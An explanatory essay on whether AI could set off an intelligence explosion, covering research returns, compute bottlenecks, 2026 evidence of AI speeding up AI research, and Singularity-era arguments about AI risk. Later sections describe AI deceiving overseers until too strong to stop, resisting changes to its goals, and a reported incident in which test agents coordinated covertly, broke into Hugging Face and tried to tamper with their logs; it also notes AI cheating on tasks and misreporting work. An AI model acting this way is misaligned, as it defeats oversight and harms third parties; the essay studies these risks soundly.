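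The ranges around those values are wide. For language models the central value is 1.89, with a 90% credible interval from 1.07 to 3.21, meaning that r has a 90% probability of lying in that range, given the statistical model and the data. For computer vision the central value is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1.

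Other researchers get similar results. Eth and Davidson estimated that r is between 1 and 4 and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli cites an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, from Ege Erdil and colleagues. Tadepalli's own estimate is based mainly on the efficiency of running models, not training them. The compute needed to do a fixed task has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by the logarithm of the second gives an r of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

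All these estimates come from years in which laboratories were rapidly buying more chips, which probably makes r look too high. Researchers and compute grew together, so counting only researchers credits them with progress that also needed the chips. Some discoveries, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring large gains only when there is plenty of training compute. In a software-driven explosion the stock of chips would hardly grow, so discoveries of this kind would help less. Even if only a third of the measured progress had depended on growing compute, an r of 1.39 would fall to 0.93.

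Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better software for using tools, and they count a brilliant researcher as equal to some number of mediocre ones. Counting authors could distort r in either direction, because nobody can say exactly which neighbouring fields contributed to progress in language models. The most serious problem seems to be that growing compute may have inflated r, since this would affect nearly every estimate. Diminishing returns are therefore a real obstacle, but the data do not show whether they are enough to prevent an intelligence explosion.

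### Can researchers replace chips?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes compute. If every idea needs a large experiment, a million more researchers will spend most of their time waiting for the same chips.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. If σ is 2, a laboratory minimizing its costs will use four times as much compute per researcher. If σ is 0, the ratio will stay the same, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute and has no use for more.

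When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits how much research gets done. For example, if σ is one half and the two inputs carry equal weight, a laboratory that starts with a balanced mix and adds infinitely many researchers, but no chips, only doubles its research output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the consequences when AI can fully replace human researchers and the stock of chips is fixed. In the table, γ (gamma) is the weight of compute in research, between 0 and 1.

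| Elasticity | Effect of adding researchers to the same chips | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | Research grows without limit | r > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | Research grows without limit, but more slowly | r × (1 − γ) > 1 |
| σ below 1 | Research approaches a ceiling | Ideas must get easier to find |

The condition is already hard to meet in the middle case. If γ were two-thirds, r would have to be above 3, and none of the central estimates for language models or computer vision is close to that. Below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improved. Hardly anyone expects that, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

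To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose and computing got cheaper. They estimated σ in two ways and got opposite answers.

The estimate of σ was 2.58 when compute was measured as the raw amount of computation. Computing had become much cheaper relative to staff, and companies had used far more of it per employee, as expected if compute could replace staff. The estimate was −0.10 when compute was measured as the number of experiments a company could afford near the scale of the largest models. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The largest models had grown so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages.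 Companies still shifted their spending towards compute, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments.

Neither version is clearly right. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and the result changed completely. The experiments version relies on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, though that number is one of the two inputs they were studying. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio did change much.

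More efficient software does not remove the problem by itself. It reduces the compute a given experiment needs, but it also lets the company train a better model with the same chips, and an experiment near that new frontier takes as much compute as before. Small experiments could get round this if they predicted what happens at large scale. A laboratory that could rely on tests a thousandth the size of its largest run could do a thousand of them with the compute for that run. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, though Chan and colleagues also point out that small tests may be a poor guide to what works at ever larger scales. If AI systems became steadily better at such extrapolation, the limit on progress would keep rising.

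There is some evidence that AI systems are getting better at choosing experiments, a skill researchers call research taste. *TasteVal* (2026) compares them with human experts at this skill. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, better taste alone can make progress accelerate. This happens in 51% of simulations with one set of the group's parameters, and using the rate of improvement in taste that *TasteVal* measured raises the figure to 88%. The increase depends on a single measurement. The test also used tasks small enough for recruited experts to attempt, so it cannot show whether good taste reduces the need for experiments near the frontier.

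*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the compute that laboratories need for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training the next model. A shortage of any of the three could slow progress. But the stock of chips is growing. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a short article by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, cites a figure that it has doubled every seven months since 2022. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds of about 50% that the software loop could keep progress accelerating by itself, about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. These odds are judgments, but they give some reason to think that a shortage of compute that stopped a software-driven explosion might only postpone one until machines were also designing and making the chips.

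Data could run short too. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that surpass them. In mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own successful attempts. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change a training program and soon see whether it runs better. It works less well in biology, where answers often come from slow and expensive laboratory work. A data shortage might therefore leave AI far ahead of people at AI research but much less far ahead elsewhere.

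### Work that only people can do

As long as some research tasks need a person, those tasks will eventually limit how fast research can advance. In Tadepalli's model, automating half of research tasks could never raise output more than about sixfold. The counterargument is that the share of tasks needing a person keeps shrinking, though how fast is an open question.

Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI will automate research from the growth of METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than the horizon and none that is longer. Under this assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Even after he subtracts the part of the trend that came from more compute, the human share shrinks more than three times as fast as an explosion requires. Automation was fast enough in 85% of his simulations, but efficiency improved fast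 enough in only 56%.

The calculation treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard, so it may be wrong to imply that human bottlenecks are the lesser problem. Deciding whether a new research direction is worth a year of a company's compute may take an afternoon. If AI cannot do that well, being able to handle longer tasks will not help, and the remaining human work will shrink more slowly than the calculation implies. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

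*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several sectors whose research helps the others. Better software speeds up chip design, better chips run more AI, and a richer economy pays for more of both. A sector can therefore take part in an explosion even if its own returns are too low to produce one. Automating 13% of tasks in every sector, including ordinary production, would be enough to make growth explosive. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. A simple simulation reaches a mathematical singularity within six years when AI automates all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere.

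The 13% threshold is surprisingly low, and it depends on the assumption that ever more output on automated tasks can make up for slow growth on the others. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti object that when tasks are harder to substitute for one another, each additional AI worker contributes less, and the resulting growth fades. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter. They show that growth can still be explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough, but not that AI will do so. They also note that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach infinite output. Their results are good evidence that an explosion does not require full automation everywhere, but they don't establish when one would happen.

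### Steps that have to wait for other steps

Training runs of three months or more set a minimum generation time, unless improvements that need no new run can replace them. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a more general limit of this kind in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell's example is a robot factory, which cannot double its productivity in the next ten minutes however many engineers it hires. Somebody has to find a possible improvement, make the change and test it, probably several times, before the factory makes robots any faster.

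Trammell thinks that only so many researchers can work usefully at once. The standard growth equation has no such limit. If λ is 1, for example, a thousand times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast, however many there already are. But some experiments consist of computations that must wait for earlier ones. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and fit the pieces together. A company with enough chips could not try every possible model at once either. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could take only two values, storing all the possible models would take a device too large for light to have crossed since the Big Bang.

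Better tools can raise the limit. A good simulator would let the factory test many changes side by side, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets one project use more of them. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and what happens after automation depends on how fast they improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual condition on r still holds.
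- If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than technology as a whole, there is an explosion, but a slower one.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

This would help explain why 20 million automated researchers might not immediately make progress several thousand times faster. Trammell expects some immediate speedup, because copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share everything they write. But copies also have the same blind spots. He suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have, though he expects AI teams to become more varied over time.

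Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. His argument mainly makes it harder to predict a date from an estimate of r. Past progress provides little evidence about the limit, because research teams were seldom large enough to reach it, and hardly anyone has tried to measure it directly.

### One project or a whole economy?

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that machines could speed up growth enormously but doubts that one of them would get far ahead of everyone else. In 1998 he modelled an economy in which computers running copies of human brains do skilled work, and predicted that the world economy would double in size every month to year. In Yudkowsky's summary of this view, which he warns Hanson had not confirmed, a single AI would be insignificant next to an economy of more than seven billion people. Discoveries come from everywhere,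 so early AIs would add a little to the total and later ones more, and people would have some chance to adapt.

Yudkowsky expected that the first system with high enough returns on self-improvement would pull ahead of the others. It could rewrite its software and buy or steal more computers without waiting for new chip factories. In his scenario, the AI then works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins by email and uses them to build molecular factories. The steady growth of the world economy did not reassure him, because people have never been able to spend the proceeds on faster or larger brains.

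The two disagreed more about where the growth would happen than about whether it would be fast. An economy that doubled every few months would grow far faster than any in history. In Davidson and colleagues' model, growth becomes explosive because its causes are spread over many sectors.

AI development so far fits neither Hanson's picture nor Yudkowsky's very well. No AI has improved itself alone in a laboratory, and the leading companies depend on chips, money and published ideas from elsewhere, as Hanson would expect. Yet a few companies hold the strongest models and enough computing power to run millions of automated researchers, which is closer to Yudkowsky's single project than to an economy of small contributors. Progress could be concentrated in those companies if the feedback loop runs mainly through software, but many more firms and countries will take part if every stage needs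 new chips and factories.

### What AI researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Field and colleagues found seven of the 25 through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts.

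Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limits on compute and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having them to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficult part was telling good ideas from bad ones.

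Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. People on both sides had explanations for this difference. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who raised the subject risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress. All of these explanations could be true, and none shows which group is right.

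The sample is small and far from random. Most of the people invited did not take part, and people who publish on self-improving AI probably take it more seriously than their colleagues do, so the figure of 20 out of 25 does not reliably represent the opinion of the field. The interviews are more useful as a list of the obstacles that informed people take seriously, though some of their judgments are already out of date. Several participants doubted that AI would soon have good research taste. About a year later, *TasteVal* found a model that chose experiments more efficiently than the human experts it was compared with.

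### Experiments that could settle it

The disagreement about compute is the easiest to test. Ho and Whitfill have suggested randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves the software. If groups with a tenth of the compute did almost as well, researchers could largely substitute for compute. If their progress fell nearly in proportion to their compute, σ would be low and a software-driven explosion much less likely. Ho and Whitfill also suggest checking whether methods that work in small training runs still work in larger ones. Only a few companies could afford the last stages of that test, since an experiment at the frontier costs as much as training a frontier model.

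Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and a fixed amount of time to work on it. One such problem is training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. At some group size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work. It is more important to measure how much that size changes when the agents get better tools for coordination. Fixing the time distinguishes the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem.

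To judge whether diminishing returns would prevent an explosion, the most useful thing to know is how fast leading models are becoming cheaper to run at the same level of ability. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for this rate produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

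AI companies already have much of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making them report, among other things, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Without those figures, outsiders cannot estimate the returns to research much better than they do now.

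## How far has AI begun to improve AI?

AI companies hold most of the data that could show whether AI is speeding up AI research. In 2026 they published some of it, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let outside researchers examine more. AI now does a large share of the work in these companies, and their models seem to be improving faster than they did in 2024 and 2025. It is much less clear how much of the speedup comes from AI, or whether the faster pace could last without more chips and staff.

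### Work inside the laboratories

At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its research and development (R&D) work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI has said that it uses AI in nearly every part of the company, and that agents that can run code help to train, evaluate and secure its future models. Google has said that its staff use AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas.

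The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of research speed. If AI instantly did all the coding for a researcher who spends half the day on it, the researcher could get through at most twice as much work, because reading results and deciding what to try next would take as long as before. AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, so the amount of code can rise without much more research getting done.

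The 26% figure is more relevant because it counts work that AI finished. But it is Anthropic's own figure, the trend covers only five months, and the quarter of the work that AI can do alone is probably not the hardest. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that take experienced researchers hours or days to complete.

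Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because Anthropic had surveyed too few people, offered them answers that were too coarse, and counted one missing response as a "no". People can also misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown itself means little now.

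### Choosing experiments

In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn published *TasteVal*, which compares Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. They found the model 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt on each task.

Chan and colleagues give other examples. AI systems working on their own have found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts did. In some situations, AI systems also predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. One automated system came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

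AI's success at selected tasks gives little idea of how well it would choose a research direction for a whole company, where the results of that choice might take a year to appear.

### Is Anthropic making faster progress?

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks trying to measure how fast AI was progressing at Anthropic, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team studied the company's data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

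The twofold estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. There is still some reason to trust the team's findings. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their expectations probably didn't bias them towards finding one.

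Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a great deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version the company thought it plausible that the pace had more than doubled, and that METR used one of its indicators to estimate a factor of 1.97. The uncertainty range of 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to show whether the pace had doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but says that they might already have crossed the threshold.

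If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates by how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for capabilities to improve twice as fast. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of each:

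speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour) × √(compute for experiments)

With the same compute, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the speed-up is now about tenfold, as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff have informally estimated it at about twelvefold. The agreement between these figures is weak evidence, because people judge such things badly and the calculation depends heavily on the square-root assumption.

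The calculation also assumes that compute for experiments did not grow any faster. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that it probably did, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. He models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would then take about 5.3 times as much labour if compute stayed on its old path, but only 2.5 times as much if compute rose in proportion. By his estimate, this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. His argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, but it does identify a real gap, since METR's confidence about training compute does not rule out a contribution from research compute. In a software-driven explosion, neither kind of compute would be growing much.

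A pseudonymous blogger offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled, and nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic was getting the same benefit from reasoning models a year later. Epoch AI also found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models.

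METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025. The disagreement is mainly about what sustains the faster pace now. If Anthropic only caught up, its progress should settle at about twice the old speed, but if AI keeps making researchers faster, the pace should keep rising. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in speed. Including the latest internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. This slightly favours METR's explanation, but the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

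### Pretraining loss at OpenAI

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. At each point in a text, it gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. A lower loss means better predictions and better compression, because a predictable text takes fewer bits to store.

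In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that progress at this kind of prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. He published the losses of OpenAI's models on text not seen in training. The table lists some of these losses, taken from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and converts each into a typical probability, assuming the losses use the natural logarithm, as is usual.

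| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The differences look small because much of any text is easy to predict, so the remaining improvements have to come from the hard parts. For example, a model may have to work out what a program does to predict its next line.

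*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss of 13 models, which OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. At the recent rate, loss would take only four to six months to fall from 0.76 to the range that Pachocki mentions.

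The factor of seven depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other. It then barely changed for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The recent fall is only about twice as fast as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although a single pair of models is also a weak baseline.

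*gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, argues that OpenAI had spent two years failing to scale up pretraining and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the sharp fall may reflect two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused compute, all taking effect within a few months. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the leading explanation. It fits the timing well, and currently seems at least as likely as the explanation that AI caused most of the fall.

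Some also doubt the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models divide text into tokens, which would make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hard to compare with later models. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

Even an accurate loss curve would leave out much of AI progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability.

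Two indexes of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and one called MCI, show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of 5 December 2026, METR offered the hypothesis that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone confirms it, the lack of a break in the indexes is a reason not to treat a sevenfold faster fall in loss as sevenfold faster progress in what models can do.

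One objection does not apply to the loss data, because the late arrival of reasoning training could not have lowered OpenAI's pretraining loss. But nostalgebraist and gw propose explanations of the same form. Each company may have sped up by catching up where it had fallen behind, Anthropic in reasoning and OpenAI in pretraining. Catching up is a one-time gain, so these explanations will become much harder to defend if both companies keep accelerating through 2027.

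### Could the loop sustain itself?

Even if AI has caused most of the recent acceleration, the feedback loop may be too weak to continue by itself. AI companies are also hiring people and buying chips, and progress could slow again if they stopped, because ideas keep getting harder to find.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep progress speeding up without any growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

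1. the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort grows by 1%, which is the returns to research effort, r;
2. the percentage by which research effort grows when AI capabilities rise by 1%;
3. the percentage by which capabilities rise when algorithms improve by 1%.

If r is 1.4 and a 10% improvement in algorithms makes AI capable enough to raise research effort by 6%, the product is 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, so progress slows down unless the company adds resources from outside. If research effort rose by 8% instead, the product would be 1.12 and progress would speed up. In the simple model of full automation, where twice the software quality means twice the researchers, the second and third numbers multiply to exactly 1, so only r matters. While people still do part of the work, r can be well above 1 without the loop sustaining itself.

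Cunningham and his co-authors estimate from the available data that, for AI progress to accelerate self-sustainingly, each additional point on the ECI would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they calculate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to about 2.4 times the original productivity, and 15% to about four times. The current loop therefore looks too weak, but they stress that the estimate is rough and that the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out reaching the threshold in the near future. Chan and colleagues likewise judge that the gains have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

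Both judgments came before METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson thinks that better models are adding much more research labour per ECI point than he had expected, which would suggest that the 9% is too low. He is less sure how much the extra labour achieves when compute is scarce. Anthropic's progress doubled while growth in training compute did not speed up, which counts against the extreme view that extra researchers hardly help. But the doubling does not test the more moderate view that a shortage of compute will cap progress at several times its present speed, or show how many algorithmic advances depend on ever larger training runs. Davidson considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before METR's report, but thinks it "could still go either way".

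Even if the loop crossed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. Cunningham and his co-authors expect growth spurts, because AI will improve some parts of model training much faster than others. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency nearly doubles, but further gains have to come from the other. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency. AI probably helps most with tasks where a computer can check the result quickly and with little compute, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with designing a new kind of model.

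For the same reason, AI could keep getting better at AI research without improving nearly as fast at most other work. Nearly all the measurements from 2026 cover tasks where this narrow acceleration would appear first: writing code, solving well-defined problems, choosing small experiments and predicting OpenAI's own software. They are therefore better evidence that AI is speeding up AI research than that a general superintelligence is close.

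## What would make a Singularity positive or negative?

An intelligence explosion could turn out well or badly whether it was fast or slow. Anyone who asked donors to pay for a better outcome had to believe that the outcome was still open. In their 2010 summary for the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that they did not see it as their job to predict whether the explosion would go well, since nobody could usefully intervene if the answer were already fixed. This reason for treating the outcome as open is not evidence that it was.

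Some researchers thought the outcome of a Singularity was more or less settled in advance, but disagreed about whether it would be positive or negative. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) describes two of them. Hugo de Garis argued that a vastly superhuman mind would almost certainly not care about people, much as people rarely change how they live for the sake of less intelligent creatures. Mark Waser argued that greater intelligence brings greater cooperation, so friendly AI is practically inevitable. Careful design is unnecessary if Waser is right and cannot help if de Garis is, in which case people should either avoid building such a mind or merge with it.

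Neither argument is convincing. Cattle did not design people, so how we treat them is weak evidence about a mind whose makers had some influence over its goals. Cooperation benefits both sides when each needs something from the other, but a superintelligence might need nothing from us. The outcome may therefore depend on the makers' choices. Yudkowsky and colleagues compared human intelligence to the first self-copying molecule, which was crude but mattered because it came first. They thought the first self-improving AIs might shape the future just as much, for similar reasons.

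The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was less sure. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) uses "Transcension" for any fundamental change in the nature of life and mind that technology brings about, however slowly. Our choices might decide which of many futures follows it. But every path might lead to the same future, or humanity might join existing minds that we cannot influence. Goertzel had no idea how likely each possibility was. If our choices make no difference to what comes afterwards, we can decide only whether to have the transition at all.

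### Danger without malice

The institute's argument for danger does not involve machines that hate people or resent working for them. It runs roughly like this:

1. Whatever an AI is trying to achieve, it can usually achieve more of it with more energy, materials and computing power.
2. People need some of the same resources to stay alive.
3. A superintelligence with access to networks and robots could take those resources, for example by harvesting all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy.
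4. If it has a use for them that serves its goals better than keeping people alive, people will probably not survive.

The goal itself can be quite harmless. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined an AI that was trained to make people smile and then covered the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

The same reasoning could lead an AI to deceive people. An AI with unsafe goals could not achieve them if people destroyed it, so it might behave well until it was too powerful to stop. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a test cannot distinguish a safe AI from an unsafe one if both would pass it.

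The argument depends on two questionable assumptions. The first is that the AI always wants more. Yudkowsky and colleagues said only that many AIs will tend towards maximizing some goal, and an AI that wanted a fixed amount of something would have much less reason to take everything. The second is that taking is easier than trading, which holds only if the AI is far stronger than everyone who might resist. So the argument shows that an AI could destroy humanity without malice, but not how probable that is. The goals that companies train into AI are not a random sample of possible goals.

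An incident in July 2026 showed the less extreme part of the pattern in real systems. As Chan and colleagues recount, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. METR, which investigated, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Nobody had given them a hostile goal, but access and concealment were useful for doing well on the test. This is far less extreme than using up the world's energy, but AI systems that seek unauthorized access to serve an ordinary goal are no longer only hypothetical.

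### Friendly AI

The institute proposed Friendly AI, meaning AI whose benevolent goals stay stable as it improves itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues preferred this to a ban because a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce, given the benefits of AI and the advantage it would give to whoever had it.

Engineers might be able to guarantee what an AI is trying to do, even if they could not guarantee the results. For example, nobody could have proved by inspecting Deep Blue that it would beat Kasparov, but an inspection might have shown that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones. A guarantee about an AI's goals would have to be extremely strong, because a self-improving AI might make a million changes to its own code. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the chance of at least one corruption would be about 63%.

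Goertzel and Pitt thought that nobody could achieve guarantees like this. A proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics and a formal definition of friendliness, though moral philosophers have long struggled to formalize human morality. It might also need a formal description of the physical world. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker now. IBM's programmers wrote Deep Blue's program for finding winning moves, so they could read it. Companies train modern language models instead, and nobody can yet read a model's goals from its billions of numerical settings nearly as confidently.

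An AI's goals also have to survive self-modification. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill people. He would refuse a pill that made him want to, because he knows he would then kill people. Most AIs would probably refuse to change their goals for the same reason, since a successor with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. If this is right, the task is to find, among all the minds engineers could build, one that wants to be friendly. Such an AI would not need an added conscience to restrain it against its wishes.

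The example assumes that Gandhi knows what the pill does. An AI that misjudged the effect of a change could lose its goals by accident. The argument also applies equally to bad goals. Yudkowsky recognized this problem by 2004, when he wrote that a self-modifying AI with a constant goal would not let anyone tamper with that goal. Stability is therefore useful only if the makers get the goal right the first time, or if the goal includes accepting correction.

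Giving an AI the right goals is difficult because people cannot say exactly what they value. Muehlhauser and Helm supported this in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) with evidence from psychology, neuroeconomics and moral philosophy. Yudkowsky imagined programmers copying only ten of a mind's 245 drives into an AI. The AI would serve those ten and disregard the rest, so it might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty.

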